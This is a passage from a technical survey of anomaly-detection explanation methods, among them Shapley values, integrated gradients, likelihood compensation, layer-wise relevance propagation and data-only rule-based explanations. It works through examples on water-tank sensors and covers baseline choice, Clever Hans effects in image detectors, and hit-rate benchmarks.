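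| Sensor 1 | (5, 0) | 25 |
| Sensor 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (5, 1) | 16 |

There are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(25-0)+(16-1)\big]=20,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(16-25)\big]=-4$$

The shares add up to 16, the difference between the record's score and the baseline's. *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists this as one of three properties that make Shapley values popular. The other two are that features with equal contributions get equal shares, and that a feature that never changes the score gets zero.

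Every additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two versions. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to the outputs of any model, while TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly but works only for models built from decision trees.

### Integrated gradients: slopes along a path

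Integrated gradients also start from a baseline, here written $x^0$. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the record, averages the slope of the score for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)}\,d\alpha$$

The difference between the sensors grows steadily from 0 to 4 on the way from (0, 0) to (5, 1). The average slope is 4 for the first sensor and −4 for the second. Multiplying these slopes by the distances of 5 and 1 gives 20 and −4, the same as the Shapley values.

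The two methods agree on the two-sensor score because its third and higher derivatives are zero. Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that the methods, averaged over the same baselines, differ only in terms that involve such derivatives.

Integrated gradients explain an anomaly using the detector's internals if the slopes come from its equations. Idé and Abe instead estimate the slopes from queries, by making small random changes to one feature at a time and averaging the resulting slopes.

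### The baseline can decide the answer

The baseline of (0, 0) is a perfectly normal pair of readings, but so is any other pair in which the sensors agree. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the following answers for the same record and the same detector:

| Baseline | Share of sensor 1 | Share of sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | 16 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 16 |

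The explanation attributes the anomaly entirely to the first sensor if the baseline is (1, 1), and entirely to the second if it is (5, 5). Choosing a baseline here amounts to guessing the true water level. An engineer who uses the average level because it seems neutral is also guessing, without realizing it.

The average may not be a normal value. If the pump is on half the time, its average state is half on, which never occurs. Normal values can also combine into an abnormal record. The original anomaly can reappear if the level comes from a normal reading of a full tank and the pump and valve states come from a normal reading of a nearly empty tank.

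Takeishi and Kawahara conclude that a good replacement depends on both the record and which features keep their values. Earlier methods did not account for both. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* uses the same reference values for every record, and a method by Giurgiu and Schumann chooses them for each record but uses the same ones for every subset of features.

Another approach is to average the score over the values that the missing features usually take, given the values of the others. This is hard for an anomaly. If the first sensor has never read 5 before, there is no data on what the second usually reads when the first reads 5. The approach can also attribute part of the score to features that the detector doesn't use. The winter detector uses only temperature, but if the tank tends to be fuller in warm weather, knowing the level changes the expected temperature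 and therefore the expected score. The explanation is then unfaithful to the detector because it attributes part of the score to the level.

For some simple detectors, this average has an exact formula. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses a detector that rebuilds each record from a few directions in the data and measures the error. This error is a sum over features, but the largest term may not belong to the abnormal feature, because an abnormal value in one feature can spoil the reconstruction of normal features related to it. In tests that replaced one value in a record with that feature's highest or lowest value, the Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the errors did.

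### Letting the detector choose the replacement

Takeishi and Kawahara's own solution is to search for the replacement values that make the score as low as possible:

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\ e(y)\quad\text{with } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x$$

If we keep the first sensor's reading at 5, the second can move to 5, which brings the score to 0. If we keep the second at 1, the first can move to 1, and the score is again 0. The score stays at 16 only if we keep both readings, so each sensor gets a share of 8. This equal split seems right for a detector that doesn't distinguish between the sensors.

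Searching separately for every subset would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara run one search with no features fixed and one for each feature with only that feature fixed. They then average these solutions to get replacements for larger subsets.

They tested the method on six datasets with four detectors each, changing one feature of a normal record and checking how high the explanation ranked it. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages scores of 1 when the altered feature comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The search for low scores did better than KernelSHAP with fixed reference values in 22 of the 24 combinations. Against KernelSHAP with the record's nearest neighbours as reference values, it did better in 15 and tied in two. On a dataset with 166 features and a detector that models density with a mixture of normal distributions, the fixed references scored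 0.25, the neighbours 0.84 and the search 0.95. All three methods use Shapley values, so the differences come from the values they substitute for the features.

The method scored only 0.56 with the same type of detector on a set of network attacks, compared with 0.87 for scoring each feature by itself. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest that the simple approach often did well because they had altered features independently of the rest of the record.

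Which replacements count as normal depends on the detector, so its mistakes carry over into the explanation. For the winter detector, a normal replacement for the temperature is below 15 degrees, even in July. An engineer examining the detector needs to see this, but it could mislead an operator who wants to know about the tank.

Averaging the results over many baselines avoids having to choose one, but the average can be unstable. Idé and Abe explained an outlier in the Boston Housing data, where a model predicts the median house price in a district from features such as the average number of rooms. They repeated the calculation with ten random samples of 100 reference records. For the number of rooms, the standard deviation of the attributions was larger than the attribution itself.

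Choices like these may help explain why attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### When the anomaly is a gap between prediction and observation

Many monitoring systems predict one measurement from the others, such as a building's energy use from the weather and the time of day. They raise an alert when the observed value $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. Idé and Abe study this case for a user who can query the model but cannot see its internals or training data.

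Suppose the model is $f=2a+b$ and a record has a = 1 and b = 3, so the prediction is 5. The slopes are 2 and 1 everywhere, so with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 1 × 3 = 3 for b. These attributions are the same whether the observed value y is 5, which matches the prediction, or 50, which differs from it by 45, because the calculation doesn't use y.

The obvious remedy is to explain the gap, $f(x)-y$, but this changes nothing. Idé and Abe prove it for each method:

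- Integrated gradients use only the slopes for a and b, and subtracting y leaves the slopes as they were.
- Shapley values use differences between two scores. Both scores contain −y, so it cancels.
- LIME fits a linear model with a constant term, and the constant absorbs y.

A companion paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), calls a method deviation-agnostic if changing y never changes its attributions. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all have this property when used to explain f(x) or f(x) − y.

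Idé and Abe conclude that these methods "cannot be a viable solution for anomaly attribution", which is a broader claim than they prove. All three proofs depend on y being a constant subtracted in the function, and they limit their problem to regression.

An unsupervised score has no separate y, because the function that the methods explain is itself the measure of abnormality. The Shapley values add up to the record's score minus the baseline's. If the second sensor had also read 5, they would have added up to 0 instead of 16 with a baseline of (0, 0). The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Takeishi and Kawahara's method or to SHAP on an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

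Nor does it apply to a likelihood, even in regression. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with constant variance, the negative log-likelihood is the squared gap, $(f(x)-y)^2$, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Its slope for each feature includes the gap itself, so y no longer cancels. The table shows the integrated gradients for the example, with baselines of 0:

| Function explained | Features | y = 5 | y = 50 |
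|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | a, b | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| f(x) − y | a, b | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| (f(x) − y)², with y fixed | a, b | −10, −15 | −190, −285 |
| (f(x) − y)², with y as a third feature | a, b, y | 0, 0, 0 | −90, −135, 2,250 |

The last two rows depend on y, but they can still be poor explanations. In the third row, a and b get negative numbers even when the observation is 50, because the baseline's prediction of 0 is even further from 50 than the record's prediction of 5. The split between a and b is also still 2 to 3. The last row correctly gives zeros throughout for an accurate prediction and attributes the error to y for a bad one. This is reasonable if the meter is broken but little help if the meter is right and one of the inputs is wrong.

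### Likelihood compensation: correcting the input

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, ask how the inputs would have to change for the observation to look normal. Their method looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that makes the observed y likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\left\{\frac{\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|\right\}$$

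The first term measures how badly the model predicts y from the corrected input, relative to the usual variance of the errors, $\sigma^2$. The other two terms keep the correction small. On a graph of the model, the ordinary gap is the vertical distance from the record to the curve, and the correction is the horizontal distance.

For f = 2a + b, the prediction at (1, 3) is 5, so an observation of 5 needs no correction, while an observation of 50 needs one that raises the prediction by 45. If $\nu$ is zero and $\lambda$ is tiny, the correction is about (18, 9), which moves the input to (19, 12), where the prediction is 38 + 12 = 50.

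The choice of penalty affects the correction, much as the choice of baseline affects Shapley values. With a tiny penalty on absolute values alone, the correction with the lowest penalty is (22.5, 0), which changes only a because each unit of a moves the prediction twice as far. Idé and colleagues use both penalties because the absolute one tends to select a single feature at random from a group of correlated ones. The size of the correction also depends on each feature's units, so they recommend scaling the inputs first.

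To find the correction, the algorithm starts near zero and estimates the slopes by querying the model around the current input. It then takes a step that reduces the gap, sets very small corrections to zero, and repeats until the gap has closed or the slope is zero. If it stops because the slope is zero, part of the gap may remain unexplained, for example when the observation is higher than any prediction the model can make nearby.

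The method needs no baseline and no training data, but it rests on other assumptions:

- The model describes normal behaviour, so a large gap means that something is unusual about the record.
- The errors follow a normal distribution. Their variance comes from other test records, with more weight on similar ones, or from prior knowledge if there are too few.
- The observation y is right, apart from ordinary noise. Idé and Abe accept that the problem is ill-posed if y is wrong by much more than that.

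If the meter had wrongly shown 50, likelihood compensation would still correct a and b.

### What the benchmarks establish

Idé and Abe compare the methods on the function $f=2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the point (1/2, 0), where the prediction is 0. Observations of 1 and −1 are anomalies, and an observation of 0 is normal.

| Method | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 |
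| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 |
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Likelihood compensation | −0.17, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |

Only likelihood compensation separates the normal observation from the two anomalies, and the direction of its correction shows whether the observation was too high or too low. With the second baseline, integrated gradients put most of the weight on $x_2$, although changing $x_2$ at this point does not affect the prediction.

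On real data, the correction can be easy to interpret. For the largest outlier in the Boston Housing data, likelihood compensation lowers the number of rooms, which means the district has rather many rooms for its house prices. LIME gives the number of rooms a positive weight because more rooms generally mean a higher predicted price, whatever the actual price was.

Idé and Abe's results on California house prices also show how such an explanation differs from one based only on how unusual each feature is. In the largest outlier, the average household was much bigger than usual, but likelihood compensation, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all gave household size almost no weight because it has hardly any relation to house prices. Likelihood compensation put most of the weight on income, which was too low for the price.

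The rankings of the features differed less than the theorem might suggest. Idé and Abe took five outliers from each of three datasets and compared the quarter of features with the largest attributions. On average, the top features from likelihood compensation overlapped with those from LIME by 80 to 100 per cent, depending on the dataset, and with those from Shapley values by 67 to 80 per cent. The similarity is easy to explain for a linear model without the absolute penalty, because the correction is then proportional to the gap multiplied by the slopes. Anyone who knows the gap and LIME's slopes can therefore work out the relative corrections. Likelihood compensation adds more when the model is strongly curved.

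None of the three datasets records which input was at fault, so the overlaps measure agreement with likelihood compensation but can't show that its answers are correct.

The companion paper extends the method to show how certain each correction is. This extension, generative perturbation analysis, treats the correction as unknown and calculates a probability distribution for each feature's part of it. A narrow peak away from zero suggests that the feature matters, while a broad, flat distribution suggests that changing the feature would make little difference to the fit.

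Idé and Abe also present the corrections as advice on "how the status quo could be changed for the better". In their example, a diabetes patient's disease had progressed less than the model predicted, and both methods lower the patient's body-mass index to a value at which the model would have predicted this good result. But the correction is not evidence that losing weight would improve the result.

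## What is lost when the explanation is separated from the detector

SHAP, LIME and likelihood compensation all need to query a model, while data-only methods do not. Explaining a record without the model suits the person who has to deal with that record, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how the detector works.

### The case for separation

Feng argues that detection and explanation should be separate tasks. On tabular data, the choice of detector strongly affects performance, so engineers need to be free to pick the best one and replace it later. An explanation method that works with any detector lets them do this. Some earlier systems used the same association rules to detect and explain anomalies, and Feng considers such models too weak or too specialised to be good detectors.

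Separating the explanation from the detector also suits most users. Feng explains the data rather than the detector's decision because users mainly want help with diagnosis. If the outlet valve is stuck, the operator has to free it regardless of how the detector detected the fault.

Feng adds that a complex detector's decision logic is far harder to work out than the cause of an abnormal record, which makes explanations of the logic less robust. This is plausible, but Feng's experiments don't test it. They measure how accurately each method identifies the abnormal features in the data, and PARs do better than SHAP and LIME. SHAP may have scored lower because it accurately described a detector that used the wrong features.

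### Two detectors with the same explanation

A data-only explanation E depends on the record x and the reference data D:

$$E=g(x,D)$$

This formula does not include the detector, so if two detectors flag the same record for different reasons, the user gets the same explanation for both alerts.

Suppose a tank's past levels were all between 2 and 9, and its past temperatures were all between 10 and 30 degrees. Detector A raises an alert when the level is above 10 and ignores the temperature. Detector B raises an alert when the temperature is above 40 and ignores the level.

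| Level | Temperature | Detector A | Detector B | Data-only explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45 | Alert | Alert | Level, temperature |
| 12 | 20 | Alert | No alert | Level |
| 6 | 45 | No alert | Alert | Temperature |

The explanation "level, temperature" is correct about the data in the top row. But an engineer who sees it with an alert from detector A may well conclude that A monitors the temperature. This is dangerous because, as the bottom row shows, A raises no alert when the tank overheats at a normal level. No data-only explanation will warn the engineer then, since nobody asks for an explanation without an alert.

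A better score or a more thorough search would not help, because the difference between A and B is not in the record or the reference data. Even methods that use the detector's list of flagged records, such as COIN, give identical explanations for two detectors that have flagged the same records so far.

In practice, an explanation based only on the data may often match the features the detector used, because a detector that responds to unusual data will tend to use the features that make it unusual. But an engineer who relies on this match assumes that the detector works properly, which may be what the engineer wanted to check.

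### What queries can and cannot settle

One query is enough to tell A from B. Lowering the temperature to 20 in a copy of the top record clears B's alert and leaves A's in place.

Querying a detector cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function. In the tank with two level sensors, the anomaly score is the squared difference between the readings. One program might compute it directly. Another might be an autoencoder that rebuilds both readings as their average and doubles the total squared error. For readings of 5 and 1, the direct program gives (5 − 1)² = 16. The autoencoder rebuilds both readings as 3 and gives 2 × (2² + 2²) = 16. The two scores match for every other pair of readings as well.

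This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust the next alert, because both programs will give that alert the same score, but it matters more to an engineer who has to repair the detector or add a third sensor.

A more practical difficulty is that an explanation is much smaller than the function it describes. Shapley values reduce the detector's behaviour to one number per feature, and very different detectors can produce the same numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how bad this can get for methods with two properties:

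- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the record and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a model that is such a sum, the two properties together fix the attribution of feature $j$:

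$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's own function and $X_j$ is the feature's value in a random baseline record. The attribution compares the record with the baseline, and the slope of $f_j$ near the record doesn't affect it.

Suppose four detectors score a tank on its temperature alone. The record is 25 degrees, and the baseline is a single reading of 15 degrees.

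| Score near the record | At 15 (baseline) | At 23 | At 25 (record) | At 27 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Falls | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Rises | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

If temperature has an attribution of 5, the detector's score may rise, fall or stay the same as the tank gets warmer. The detector may also respond to small changes in temperature when the attribution is 0.

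The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". The user sees only the attributions. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

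$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The user therefore cannot rely on them to learn which way to change a feature, or whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary over an interval around the record, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include every model that behaves in one of the two described ways near the record and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly for linear models.

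Attributions could fail for the least favourable model and still be right most of the time, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. For the simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that at $x=1$, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from that of the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of their real datasets and asked the same two practical questions about 20 records. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

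None of these experiments involved anomaly scores, and the theorem doesn't apply to every detector. An isolation forest's score changes in steps, and a reconstruction error can't be negative, so neither model meets the richness condition as stated. The detectors in the temperature table show that the underlying problem remains, since their scores are never negative and the example would work just as well if those scores changed in steps.

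Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide on their question first and then query the model directly. To learn whether a warmer tank would get a higher score, an engineer can run the detector with the tank's temperature set to several values around 25 degrees.

Attributions to single features can also fail when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that they fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features avoid the failure. This is a reason to name {Level, Pump, Valve} together rather than give each feature its own weight.

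### Tracing a score back through the detector

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a score by passing it backwards through the steps that produced it. At each step, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and the total stays the same.

D2Neighbors, a simple detector for images, shows how this works. Its score $o(x)$ is roughly the squared distance from the image $x$ to the nearest training images $u_j$. LRP first divides the score among the training images, with most of it going to the nearest:

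$$R_j=\frac{\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_i\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-u_i\rVert^2)}\;o(x)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. LRP then divides each $R_j$ among the pixels in proportion to the squared differences. If a training image receives 10 and differs from $x$ by 3 in one pixel and by 1 in another, those pixels get 9 and 1. If the detector has neural network layers before the distances, LRP continues through them, typically dividing each neuron's amount among its inputs in proportion to each input times its weight.

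With this method, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, found the two-detector problem in real models. They took pictures of handwritten digits and inverted the pixels in a stripe down each side. They tested a kernel density model, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model, which is a neural network that maps normal images close together. All three detected the altered pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 100 per cent. But on a picture of a 1, the density model's score came from the stripes and parts of the digit, while the deep model's came mainly from vertical edges. The autoencoder's score came from similar areas to the density model's, and also from the corners.

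### The wood grain and the stain

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's unintended gestures. In machine learning, a model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gives right answers for reasons unrelated to the true cause.

Ruff and colleagues found an example in MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects. They tested nine detectors on pictures of wood, and the kernel density model had the highest AUC, at 94.7 per cent. This was surprising because the model compares raw pixels, without the higher-level features that deep networks learn. For a piece of wood with a liquid stain, LRP attributed the score mostly to the vertical stripes of the grain and hardly at all to the stain. The stripes happened to correlate with defects in the test pictures, so the AUC did not reveal the problem.

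*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the structure of the model, so more training images would not fix it. With tens of thousands of pixels, the distances between pairs of images are all nearly the same. The density score is then close to the squared distance from the average training image, apart from a constant. Averaging many pieces of wood presumably blurs out the grain, so strong stripes count as a large deviation and a small stain adds little.

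The other detectors had different faults. For a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details around the edge, which it had reconstructed less well than the contamination. To find such cases, Kauffmann and colleagues measure how closely the explanation matches a map of the defect, and subtract this accuracy from the accuracy of detection, both on a scale up to 100. The difference was 62.6 for the density model on wood and 76.0 for the deep one-class model on toothbrushes. A large difference may not mean the detector is at fault, because a noisy explanation of a sound detector would also produce one.

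Ruff and colleagues used what they had learned to repair the density model by blurring the pictures horizontally before computing distances, which weakened the stripes. The explanations became slightly more similar to the defect maps, from 0.34 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the AUC fell to 87 per cent. They regard the lower AUC as more realistic. However, the explanations changed little, and they did not test the repaired model on wood in which stripes and defects are no longer correlated.

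### A flaw that pixels hardly show

The strongest evidence that such faults matter comes from *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much worse the detector performed when conditions changed. It used the five MVTec-AD products on which D2Neighbors works well, with an F1 score above 0.9 for each. LRP showed that the scores came largely from pixels in the defects, as expected of a sound detector, but a noticeable part came from the background.

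Kauffmann and colleagues explained the same scores in terms of frequencies to find out what was in the background. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to detail that changes with every pixel. They inserted this transform and its inverse in front of the detector. The two cancel out, so the detector's output stays the same, but LRP can now stop between them and divide the score among the wave patterns. Most of the background contribution came from the high frequencies, the finest detail in the image.

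A made-up example shows why a pixel map can hide this. Suppose a defect covers 4 pixels, each differing from the nearest training image by 0.5, and 100 background pixels differ alternately by +0.1 and −0.1. Each defect pixel contributes 0.25 to the squared distance and each background pixel only 0.01, so the defect stands out on the map. But the defect and the background each contribute 1 in total (4 × 0.25 and 100 × 0.01). If the squared distance is broken down by frequency instead, nearly all of the background's share falls on the highest frequencies, where it is easy to see.

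Suppose a normal image has the same background noise, so it scores 1, while the defective image scores 2 and the threshold is 1.5. Smoothing cancels the alternating noise and leaves most of the defect, so the normal image then scores about 0 and the defective one about 1. The detector now misses the defect. An engineer could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but would have to know why the scores had fallen.

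Kauffmann and colleagues produced this kind of failure by changing how the software shrinks the photographs to the detector's input size. The new method smooths the image as it shrinks it, which if anything improves the quality. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. They ran the same test on PatchCore, a stronger detector that compares small patches using features from a pretrained network, and then added a blur in front of each detector to remove the high frequencies:

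| Detector | F1 with the original resizing | F1 with the new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The blur's success supports the diagnosis. So does the result for a version of D2Neighbors that adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Its score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. Small differences count for more without squaring, so in the made-up example the background would contribute 10 and the defect only 2.

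The pixel explanation was faithful, but pixels were the wrong units for describing this fault. The same can happen with tabular data. If a detector responds to the difference between two sensors, an explanation that can only give each sensor a weight will not make that clear, however accurate the weights are.

None of these studies tried a data-only or query-based method on the same pictures, so they don't show that exposing the faults required an explanation from the detector's internals. A query-based method might have found the resizing problem if someone had thought to blur a copy of a picture and score it again. A data-only method that uses pixel densities might have pointed to the wood grain, but it would have given the same explanation for every detector that flagged the picture.

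### What it costs to use the internals

An explanation based on a detector's internals can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs, so it can also give different explanations for the same function. Ruff and colleagues point out that several networks can be equivalent to the same detector, and that LRP's result depends on which one the analyst chooses.

The two programs for the level sensors, with readings of 5 and 1, show how large the difference can be. In the program that subtracts, the readings contribute 5 and −1 to a difference of 4, so LRP gives them 16 × 5/4 = 20 and 16 × (−1/4) = −4. In the autoencoder, both readings are 2 away from their rebuilt value of 3, so each gets 8 if the rebuilt values are treated as fixed, as Kauffmann and colleagues did in 2020. Each answer is faithful to its program's computation, but an operator deciding which sensor to check gets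 different advice.

Some detectors produce the explanation as part of the score. Diop's detector does this without extra computation, and *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) does it for images. Each output value of its network depends only on a small region of the image. Together the outputs form a coarse map of the image, and the anomaly score is the sum of the map's values. The maps showed that the detector relied on watermarks, a Clever Hans effect.

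The restriction on the network reduces the detector's accuracy somewhat. On a benchmark built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a similar detector without the restriction. The map also shows only where the anomaly is, not whether the detector responded to the colour, texture or shape of that region.

Any explanation tied to a detector can also go out of date when the detector changes. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this with isolation forests on card transactions, using ExIFFI to explain the results. At each cut on a record's path through a tree, ExIFFI divides the number of training records that reach the cut by the number that go the same way as the record, and credits the result to the feature used for the cut. If 200 records reach a cut and only 4 go the same way as the flagged record, the feature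 gets 50. ExIFFI adds up these credits over all the cuts and trees.

Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions and a new one on each of four later periods. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the score changed. Replacing the features from the old forest's explanations still changed the new forests' scores substantially, but always less than replacing those from the new forests' own explanations. The gap did not grow over time. The explanations were also hard to read, because in the first later period the top five of 376 features together held only 18 per cent of the total importance.

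Retraining a model can change an explanation even if the data stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. If two equally good models are trained with different random numbers, one may rely more on income and the other more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is then wrong about one of them, unless it reports a tie and leaves the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent.

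They studied models trained on labelled data, but the argument should apply to any pair of detectors that rely on different correlated features. It gives another reason to separate the explanation from the detector. If the detector is retrained overnight and an operator sees "sensor 1" on Monday and "sensor 2" on Tuesday for the same kind of fault, the operator may lose confidence in both. A data-only explanation avoids this as long as the reference data stay the same.

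### Training a detector to report on itself

Newer detectors based on large pretrained networks make feature-level explanations harder. FoMo-0D, a transformer pretrained on synthetic datasets, takes a set of normal records and a new record, and scores the new one in a single pass without further training. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks called heads, which read FoMo-0D's internal representation of the record and report something other than the score. FoMo-0D itself stays frozen, so its alerts don't change.

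One head estimates severity by sorting records into "surely normal", "likely normal", "likely outlier" and "surely outlier". It learns from synthetic data, where the true density around each record is known. Within each class, the median density separates "surely" from "likely". The other head estimates uncertainty, which is usually measured by running the network several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much the score varies. This head learns to predict in one pass the result of ten such runs.

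The heads add less than 2 per cent to the running time, but training them took 12 and 18 hours on one graphics processor, with 400,000 synthetic datasets each. On new synthetic data, the severity head's category was right 59 per cent of the time, averaged over the four categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On a real dataset of heart measurements, 0.6 per cent of the "surely normal" records were outliers, compared with 15 per cent of the "likely normal" ones. The uncertainty head's ranking of records correlated with the slow method at 0.9 or higher on most of 47 real datasets.

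Other heads failed on real data. Klüttermann and colleagues trained one to predict how well FoMo-0D would perform on a whole dataset. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with FoMo-0D's actual performance on synthetic data and about zero on real data. An engineer who had tested this head only on synthetic data would have wrongly trusted its predictions on real data.

A head can read the detector's internals without explaining the alert. The severity head learns to estimate how unusual a record is, which is a property of the data, and it may use different parts of the representation from those that produced the score. The uncertainty head describes the detector, but only how stable its score is.

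Neither head's output shows which features made a record abnormal. FoMo-0D mixes all of a record's columns in its first layer, so later layers don't represent them separately. Klüttermann and colleagues expect that built-in feature-level explanations will need an architecture that preserves the identity of each column.

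## Testing whether an explanation is right

Researchers test whether an explanation is right about the data by comparing it with features they know to be abnormal. They test whether it is faithful to the detector by changing the features it names and running the detector again. The two tests can give opposite results, as in the example of the water tank and its winter detector. If the detector's score is the number of degrees above 15, the tank record, at 25 degrees, scores 10.

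| Explanation | Abnormal features named | Score after giving the named features typical winter values |
|---|---|---|
| Level, pump, valve | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Temperature | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The top explanation passes only the test of correctness, and the other passes only the test of faithfulness.

Correctness about the anomaly and faithfulness to the detector need separate tests, but it is easy to run one and report the result as the other. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes its explanations as largely faithful to the detector because they match the true type of anomaly in 73.8 per cent of cases. That figure measures correctness. If a detector flags a stained piece of wood because of its grain, a faithful explanation should name the grain, even though the stain is the true anomaly.

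### Planted anomalies and the hit rate

Testing whether an explanation is right requires knowing which features are abnormal, and Feng found no public table of real data with such labels. Feng instead created anomalies in 17 datasets by taking normal test records and altering one to three randomly chosen features in each, then used the altered features as the right answer. An isolation forest and an autoencoder scored the altered records, and Feng kept only the ones they flagged.

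Each explanation method ranks the features of a flagged record, and the hit rate is the share of the altered features that appear near the top. If $g$ is the number of altered features,

$$\text{HitRate@}P\%=\frac{\text{altered features among the top } \lfloor P\%\times g\rfloor}{g}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the altered features are {2, 6} and a method ranks the features [2, 3, 6, 1, 5, 4]. At 100 per cent, only the top two places count. They hold features 2 and 3, so the hit rate is 0.5. At 150 per cent the top three places count, both altered features are among them, and the hit rate is 1.0. The extra allowance does nothing for a record with one altered feature, because 1.5 rounds down to 1.

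| Method | Uses the detector's outputs? | Hit rate at 100% | Hit rate at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| COIN | No | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | Yes | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ATON | No | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| PARs | No | 0.66 | 0.70 |

PARs gain little at 150 per cent, probably because they list only the features on the right-hand side of five broken rules. Several rules may have the same feature there, so the list can be too short to fill the extra places.

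The number of features has a large effect on the results, which the averages don't show. On hit rate at 100 per cent, SHAP scored best on seven datasets, six of which have 13 features or fewer. PARs came first or tied for first on another seven, all with at least 18 features. On satimage-2, which has 36 features, SHAP scored 0.16 and PARs 0.56.

Guessing also works much better on datasets with few features. A random ranking of $d$ features has an expected hit rate of $g/d$ at 100 per cent. If records with one, two and three altered features are equally common, that comes to 0.67 on the dataset with three features and 0.06 on satimage-2. The five methods scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on the three-feature dataset, only 0.07 to 0.23 above guessing. LIME's 0.04 on satimage-2 is no better than guessing.

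### What planting takes for granted

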